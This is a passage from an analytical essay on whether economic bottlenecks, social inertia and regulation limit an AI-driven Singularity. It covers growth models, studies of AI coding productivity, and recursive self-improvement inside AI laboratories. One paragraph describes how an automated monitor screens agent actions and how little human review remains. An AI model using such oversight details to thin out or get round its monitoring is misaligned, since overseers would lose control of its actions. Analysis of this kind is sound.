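Suppose people keep 10 per cent of the tasks and their input doesn't change. If the automated input rises a hundredfold, output is 1 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about nine times what it was. However large the automated input becomes, the second term stays at 0.1, so output can never exceed ten times its starting level. If people keep only 1 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is a hundred times the starting level.

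| Automated input | Output if people keep 10% of tasks | Output if people keep 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

Baumol's disease appears here too. When the automated input has grown a hundredfold, the 10 per cent of tasks that people still do absorbs 92 per cent of all spending.

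The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With a human share of 10 per cent, it is 2.7 times the starting level if σ is 0.3 and a thousand times if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti, who use 0.3, calculate how much output would rise if machines did a whole category of work with infinite productivity. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so automating it completely would raise total output by less than 1 per cent. Automating all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.5, automating remote work would raise output by 50 per cent, and if σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

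These ceilings also hold only if the human input stays fixed. Suppose people had been doing all the tasks in the first example, and everyone whose task a machine took over moved to the remaining tenth of tasks and did them equally well. The human input to those tasks would rise tenfold, and so would the ceiling, from ten to a hundred. Retraining nine tenths of the workforce would take a long time, but that would delay growth rather than lower the ceiling. A shrinking population would lower it.

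A ceiling on output could still be high enough to allow a Singularity. If output rose ninefold in ten years, it would grow by about 25 per cent a year, which would upset most people's plans even if growth then nearly stopped. A fixed ceiling does rule out rapid growth that continues indefinitely.

### When the ceiling rises

The ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. With σ at 0.5, it doubles each time the human share halves. If the share halved every ten years, the ceiling would rise by about 7 per cent a year, and if it halved every two years, by about 41 per cent. A bottleneck therefore caps growth while the human share stays fixed, but only delays it if the share keeps shrinking towards zero.

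The last step in automation matters most. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft's crew goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when the crew goes from one to none, as in a drone.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this reasoning into a model of AI in a 2019 book chapter. They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation, in which machines take over more and more tasks at a pace set outside the model. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains that the model can combine nearly complete automation with limited growth, because the tasks that resist improvement hold back the rest. This helps explain how economies could automate so much in the past while growing at a steady rate. But if AI automates research as well as goods production, growth can accelerate, and under some conditions output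 becomes infinite in a finite time.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast the human share has been falling. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far machines had taken over each task in different years. For private business as a whole, they estimated the automated share at 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The human share therefore fell from 67 to 19 per cent, or by about 1.7 per cent a year, a rate that halves it roughly every forty years. At that rate, it would take about 135 years to fall to a tenth of its 2023 level.

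On this account, automation is the main source of past growth. It raises growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had still improved as they did, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti then project the process forward under two rates of machine improvement. If machines improve as fast as they have in private business generally, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been with no acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before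 2060, unless some essential tasks can be done only by people.

At each speed they also try three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower projection, the first assumption eventually leads to explosive growth and the second to growth of about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. But the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. So if the slower projection is right, forecasters won't be able to tell from growth figures for the rest of this century whether the bottleneck is a delay or a cap. They will have to judge by asking why people still do the remaining tasks.

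The numbers are fragile. The paper is a draft and calls its use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation in private business was half what ChatGPT reported, the inferred minimum by which machines improve faster than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 0.5 per cent figure for people comes from introspection.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, "which delays the large gains". For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses this as a medium-term forecast. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but expects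 growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses. Part of the disagreement is about how soon the automation will happen, and therefore about when rapid growth would begin.

### Two attempts to date the acceleration

Robin Hanson made an argument purely about timing nearly thirty years earlier, a few months before his debate with Vinge. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he accepted that very rapid growth is "possible in principle" and asked what it would require.

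His answer starts from saving. People prefer to consume now rather than later, so they invest only if the return is high enough to make up for the wait. Let v be the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of an investment's return that the investor keeps. (The rest goes to other people, for example to competitors who copy an invention.) With Hanson's standard assumptions about impatience and risk, the growth of income per person, g, satisfies

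g + n = v × (p + g)

where n is population growth and p is the rate at which people discount the future. For 1995 he put n at 1.4 per cent, p at 3 per cent and v at 68 per cent, which gives growth of 2 per cent a year. If v were 90 per cent, growth would be 13 per cent, and if it were 95 per cent, 29 per cent. As v approaches 100 per cent, growth has no upper limit.

Hanson estimated that v was 13 per cent in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825 and 50 per cent in 1905. From 1905 to 1995 it rose by 18 percentage points, and at that pace the remaining 32 points would take another 160 years. This agrees with his conclusion that the economy might reach the fast mode in "roughly another century and a half", or around 2150.

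He doubted that any single technology could bring the date much closer. To do so, it would have to raise the return on even the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding, which means improving nearly every kind of capital at once. Otherwise something else would become the bottleneck. His list of candidates includes land, energy, specialised labour and waste disposal, and two social ones, legal adjudication and regulatory approval. He argued that even if electricity were free to generate, it would make little difference at first, because most of what consumers pay covers transport. The estimate rests on four rough data points, the earliest of which he called "very crude". An AI able to do almost any job might also be the kind of broad technology he thought unlikely.

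Nordhaus modelled an economy in which labour is scarce and information technology improves rapidly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, improvements in computing eventually become irrelevant to growth. If it is above 1, growth has no limit. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Nordhaus defined the Singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year and tested six signs that it might be approaching, mostly with American data up to about 2015.

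| Sign | Finding |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | no: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | no |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | yes, but slowly |
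| Other industries show hidden productivity gains from computing | no |

Three signs of an approaching Singularity are absent, one is ambiguous and two are weakly present. Even those two suggest a long wait. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when about 80 per cent of income goes to capital. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information technology would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity might plausibly be 100 years away or more.

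This is evidence against early dates, but it is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus got the two waiting times by extending past trends in a straight line, although the hypothesis he was testing predicts acceleration. The capital share may also be the wrong thing to watch, because a steady share doesn't rule out a coming acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's projection based on the computer industry, growth can explode while capital's share of income stays at about 37 per cent, because machines take over more tasks while the tasks they already do become cheaper. And an elasticity close to 1 may not stay there, as Nordhaus says.

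### If AI can do every job

Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that AI can flexibly replace people across most or all of the economy. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by more than 30 per cent, and give three arguments for expecting it.

Most importantly, if AI systems could do the work people do, investment could increase the number of workers as well as the number of machines. Today a rich country can build more factories but can't produce more adults to work in them. With AI workers, all the main inputs would grow along with output, including researchers, whose ideas make every other input more productive. Doubling the inputs would then more than double output, so growth would speed up. Erdil and Besiroglu find that this holds even though new ideas are becoming harder to discover.

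In their second argument, rapid growth requires no new ideas. They estimate that hardware able to match the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If software could use that power as efficiently as the brain does, and the world invested about a fifth of its income, the number of artificial workers would grow fast enough to raise output by more than 30 per cent a year. Delays of a few years in building the machines would lower that rate only slightly. The third argument is that automating a great deal of work within a short period would produce a surge in output, even if the surge didn't last.

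Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, inputs such as land and energy that nobody can quickly produce more of, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and a preference for human-made goods. They conclude that none is decisive. Many of the objections lack numbers. Someone who says that energy will limit growth, for instance, should also say at what level, because a limit that allows output to rise a thousandfold wouldn't prevent an explosion. They take regulation more seriously, but argue that to prevent explosive growth it would usually need lasting worldwide coordination and control over many separate developers, while the cost of training AI systems keeps falling. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure.

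The two camps disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do everything, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold it back. They disagree about how long people will keep doing some of the essential tasks.

### What keeps people in the process

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that they think people will probably keep for decades: sitting up at night with a confused dementia patient, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten, closing a difficult business deal and playing professional sport. The obstacles to automating these jobs differ. Rewiring mostly requires technique, so a sufficiently dexterous robot could do it. Sport depends on what audiences prefer, and people still pay to watch sprinters even though machines have been faster for well over a century. Parents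 might refuse to leave small children with a machine, and the law might forbid it even if some parents were willing.

The preference for human workers may be the most durable of these bottlenecks, because no invention makes it obsolete. If people always want human teachers, nurses and musicians, a large part of spending will go to work that improves slowly, and measured growth may stay modest. But people consume most of these services directly, and few are inputs to other production, so the preference need not slow chip factories or laboratories. Technology could then transform the world even while statistics showed moderate growth, which makes a strong preference for human services better evidence against explosive growth than against a Singularity.

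Legal requirements often apply to steps that all later work depends on, such as approving a drug, a power station or a building. Their wording determines whether they cap output. A court with ten judges can't decide a hundred times as many cases if a judge must spend an hour on each, however good its software becomes. It can if the law requires only a judge's signature, and the human share of the work then shrinks without any change in the law.

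The pressure to relax such rules would also grow. In the worked example, human tasks take 10 per cent of spending at first and 92 per cent after the automated input has risen a hundredfold. A rule that once added little to prices would then account for most of them, and a country that dropped it could grow several times richer than its neighbours. But the people who do the protected work would be receiving most of the economy's income, so they would have the motive and the money to defend the rule. A legal bottleneck could therefore last for decades, but it would be permanent only if every important country kept it.

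### Software as a test case

Programming is the best place to observe bottlenecks, because AI tools are unusually good at it and developers' systems record every stage of the work. A developer saves a set of changes as a "commit", submits one or more commits for colleagues to review as a "pull request", and eventually publishes a new version of the program as a "release".

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what happened to their output. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work unsupervised, produced far more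 code but only a little more finished software:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, even lower than the figure Jones and Tonetti use. In the worked example, that would put the ceiling at only 2.2 times the starting level. The gains shrink again when the software reaches users. New apps have become more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but people's total use of new apps has not risen in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time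 to find them.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so they may have differed from their matches in ways the data don't show. Demirer and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand and that adopting non-AI tools did not produce the same effect. Their data come mainly from public projects and leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

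In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one such company, using data on 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. By the end of the study period, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that output rose by a factor of 1.46. The gain was about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI and grew with use. It was concentrated in newer parts of the code, and adoption had no clear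 effect in parts begun before 2022.

Review became the bottleneck, as the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded mostly by having machines review the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment. The human share of the work was shrinking, which has to happen if a bottleneck is only to delay growth and not cap it.

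Nobody knows yet what harm this may have done. The share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss faults that take months to appear. Pull requests are also an intermediate product, and in Demirer and colleagues' data a 2.5-fold rise in pull requests came with only a 1.3-fold rise in releases. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools. The company could also reduce human review by changing its own practice, whereas a hospital would usually need a change in the law to reduce human review of prescriptions.

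## Whether social obstacles reach AI research itself

The strongest reply to arguments from social inertia starts from the fact that AI laboratories, like the software company that He and colleagues studied, can largely decide for themselves how they work. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few laboratories, which do not need permission from hospitals, schools or most firms to use their own systems.

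### A loop inside the laboratory

The reply has three premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research, or enough of it to speed it up a great deal.
2. Better software makes AI systems better researchers, so each gain in software helps to produce the next.
3. While it runs, this loop needs little from the wider economy.

If the premises are true and the feedback is strong enough, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before most offices have finished updating their purchasing rules. This is called a software-only intelligence explosion, because the laboratory improves its programs without adding more chips.

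AI research suits automation unusually well. Most of it consists of writing code, training models and reading the results, and a laboratory can use its newest model without holding a tender or waiting for a regulator. It can still be slow to adopt the model, however. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that it actually does, because slow adoption or regulation might keep people in jobs that machines could fill.

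Gains in software can lead to further gains in two ways. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable software can do tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both. It treats research tasks as weak links, much as Jones and Tonetti treat tasks in the whole economy.

An objection based on social inertia works only if the third premise is false, and some recent evidence supports that premise. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Work inside the AI laboratories changed enormously over the same period. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such change can't continue without the real-world feedback they think strong AGI needs.

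Cunningham and colleagues suggest a position between these two. The loop needs only the "narrow" abilities that help to improve algorithms, and an AI might become very good at making training cheaper while hardly improving at medicine or negotiation. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and would expect it to appear in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A narrow acceleration might not produce the general greater-than-human intelligence that the Singularity requires. But a narrow system could discover, say, a way of learning from far fewer examples, and progress would then quickly become broad.

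### How strong the feedback has to be

Good's loop leads to an explosion only if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought set out the condition that each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of software quality.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. If doubling the effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, the next doubling takes less time than the last one.

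Let A be the efficiency of the software, R the research effort and r the number of doublings of A that each doubling of R buys in the long run. A standard growth equation is then

dA/dt = c × R × A^(1−1/r)

where c is a constant. With R proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1−1/r), which rises with A if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows:

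| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26% longer | 17.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. So even when the condition fails, the software still improves a great deal, but it takes decades. The condition therefore bears much more on the claim that the Singularity will come quickly than on the claim that it will come eventually.

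The real value of r seems to be close to the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has tripled each year and that the researchers and chips used to improve it have also tripled, which makes r about 1. But the estimates they list for software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and tenfold would make r about 2.1.

r can also change. If a program that runs on the chips is already at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Or if training a model involves two processes that cost the same and AI speeds up only one of them, making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

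Davidson and Houlden list r as one of four quantities that determine the outcome in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The others are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance between today's software and the best software possible, and the diminishing returns to having many researchers work at once. The table above omits the last of these. Ten thousand copies of one AI may well have the same idea at the same time, and doubling their number would then yield less than twice the progress.

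### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers seldom know that an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, most of the new researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

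Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure how far researchers' labour can replace computing power in AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which also determines whether output has a ceiling in the economic models. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with smarter or more researchers could get by with fewer experiments. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. In that model, the elasticity is about zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

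Two reasonable models thus give opposite answers, and there is too little data on wages and research computing to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

The disagreement is really about the size of experiment that researchers need. More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so if small trials are a good guide to what works in large models, the loop supplies its own experiments. If good ideas show their worth only at full size, it does not. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithms improved the efficiency of training by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times at a small one. They give an extreme version of this pattern, in which a model's capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

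C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the laboratory lacks the chips to use the better algorithms. They also give a reason to doubt that this limit must always hold. Researchers expected more chips every year, so they had little incentive to look for algorithms that work well without more chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply might look harder.

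A laboratory could help settle the matter by giving randomly chosen teams more computing power or more labour and comparing their progress or, more cheaply, by asking its managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either. OpenAI has asked its researchers a related question, and *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. This suggests that computing power is not yet the only constraint on research, since researchers would otherwise give up very little of it for agents. The finding doesn't show what would happen if the agents did ten times as much work on the same chips.

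### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Most of the evidence on the first two premises comes from the companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic published internal figures on Claude, its language model, in *When AI builds itself*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index the company added in September, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. On the index's scale, AI "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

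| Measure | Measured by | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, reported by Mint | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | OpenAI | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
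| Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete alone | OpenAI | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

All four figures rose quickly, but none measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Demirer and colleagues found that far more code led to only a few more releases, which is a good reason to agree. The index has a similar weakness, because AI could lead a quarter of the work and still leave the slowest steps to people. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

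Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its newest model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A review by METR (2026), an independent group that assesses AI risk, gives further reason for doubt. It found that a staff survey used in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. But METR also said the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it.

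AI has made the largest gains in tests with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another trial, agents worked on whether a weak AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

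Judgement about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A second AI, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So AI could already have helped researchers with many of their mistakes, but it could not yet replace them when their own judgement was good.

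When outside groups test AI on complete research projects, the results are less favourable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The test covered only one technique, perhaps an unusually good one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the wider literature, found systems that keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making further ones, but no proof that such improvement reliably accelerates.

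### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They multiply three numbers:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability)

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In these units, the last number is about 6.5 and r is about 1, so the middle number has to exceed about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make the laboratory's research about 15 per cent more productive.

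Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model dates from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

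The conclusion depends on the estimates used, and Cunningham and colleagues call their own calibration very rough. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 per cent a point, far below the threshold. With the paper's highest estimate of software progress, tenfold a year, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent gain would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

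On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed study so far of a single laboratory. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing its staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.) METR estimated that, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI.

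That would put Anthropic roughly at a threshold it had set for itself, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. As recently as August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

METR's report is strong evidence that progress sped up and weaker evidence of why. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the study, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had a good deal to gain from the estimate, though none of this makes it wrong.

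A twofold speed-up could also come from a loop that can't sustain itself. At 9 per cent a point, Cunningham and colleagues' three numbers multiply to about 0.56, so one improvement leads to about 2.3 in total before the effect dies away. A loop of that strength can more than double the pace set by growing numbers of researchers and chips, but progress would slow down again if those numbers stopped growing.

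### Where society still reaches the laboratory

Society's ability to slow that growth depends partly on chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has recently been doubling about every seven months, and every new data centre needs a site, a grid connection and local acceptance. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Anthropic also names chip factories and grid expansion as possible limits on progress, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

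A software-only explosion would by definition need no new data centres. Whether thinking can replace experiments that need computing is disputed. If it can, a county council that refused a building permit would hardly affect AI research. Otherwise the refusal would matter a great deal, but it would still only delay the research. Suppose opposition and slow grid connections stretched the doubling time of computing capacity from seven months to fourteen. After five years, capacity would be about 20 times today's level instead of 380 times, and it would reach 380 times after ten years.

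Slow adoption in the rest of the economy affects AI laboratories mainly through their funding. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the figure had risen by 62 per cent in a month. Laboratories pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so for now their budgets depend on how much revenue investors expect. Investors could keep funding them for years even if hospitals are slow to buy. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress depends on more computing power, even minor delays in selling AI will slow the growth of revenue and then of research. Even enthusiastic investors could not fund rapid growth in spending indefinitely. A laboratory that spent $10 billion this year and tripled its budget annually would need $2.4 trillion five years from now.

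People at AI labs still have to check what the machines produce. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models two ways such a research process weakens the self-improvement loop. Part of each gain may be lost before it helps the next round of research, and the rest arrives late. Losses can leave the loop too weak to sustain itself, while delays mostly change how fast it runs.

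Even so, a fixed delay can rule out the most extreme outcome, in which infinitely many generations of AI arrive in a finite time. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, and the first takes twelve months: ten months of work that AI can speed up, and two months of human review and security tests that it can't. The next generations take 7, 4.5 and 3.25 months, and the time approaches 2 months but never gets shorter than that. Infinitely many generations would fit into 20 months if the review and tests took no time, but the two-month delay limits them to six a year at most. Six doublings a year would still make research 64 times as fast, so a Singularity would still be quite possible.

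Laboratories can also automate the checking, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor screened every action before it ran, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Such checks slow the loop very little. Requiring a person to approve each step would slow it much more, but a law or a company's own decision to pause would have to impose that requirement, since inertia works against it here.

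METR apparently looked for such obstacles too. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, it found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow the models' progress over the following year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

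### Which forecasts inertia can lower

A forecast that some laboratory will have a superhuman AI researcher by 2030 should hardly change because schools are slow to buy software or doctors distrust chatbots. Such facts matter to the forecast only if they affect the laboratory's money, or its data if it needs any from schools and hospitals. To lower that probability, a forecaster needs evidence about experiments, chips, investors or r. General social inertia matters more to a forecast of AI that surpasses people at everything, because Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that some abilities can only be learned on the job.

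Social obstacles count most against forecasts of a changed world. Suppose someone gives a 40 per cent chance to a software-only explosion by 2035, and a 50 per cent chance that, if it happens, its effects transform society within five years. Together these imply a 20 per cent chance of a Singularity by 2040 through this route. A critic who shows that institutions are slower than the forecaster thought might halve the second number, which would cut the result to 10 per cent but leave the 40 per cent chance of an explosion unchanged. Anthropic concedes that recursive improvement would not immediately change how industry, society or markets work, and observes that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

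However, AI can affect people who haven't adopted it. In the first weeks of a project to find security flaws, an Anthropic model found more than ten thousand serious ones in important software. A bank that has never bought an AI product still has to fix its systems before somebody else's AI finds the same flaws, and slow procedures put it in more danger. Slow institutions are therefore better evidence against early benefits from AI than against early disruptions.

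## Laws, bans and voluntary pauses

Unlike the habits of hospitals and insurers, a law can close an AI laboratory. Chalmers included such "active prevention" among his defeaters. Many people who expect a Singularity reply that laws and pauses can only postpone it. If so, these measures count against claims that it will come soon, but not against the claim that it will come eventually. That reply depends on assumptions about rivals, secrecy and cost. Evidence for judging it comes from past restraints on other technologies and from efforts since 2025 to restrain AI.

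### Why a ban might only delay

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". In his view, advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

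Vinge used the same reasoning against rules that stop short of a ban. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous one. A ban on AI would also leave open other routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought people might become superhuman through better networks and closer links with computers, and that most of those working on these technologies didn't see where their work was leading.

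If Vinge is right, the possibility claim implies the eventual claim, and a Singularity that could happen but never does is ruled out.

Kurzweil made a similar point in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He compared controversies such as the one over embryonic stem cells to stones in a river, with progress flowing around them. Stem cells turned out to be a good example. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka made cells much like embryonic ones from the ordinary cells of mice, and a year later he and James Thomson did the same with human cells. The method required no eggs or embryos. Greely (2020) explains in *Human reproductive cloning* that this also cast doubt on the value of cloning human embryos for their stem cells. A ban on large training runs would fail in a similar way if someone found a route to superhuman AI that didn't need them.

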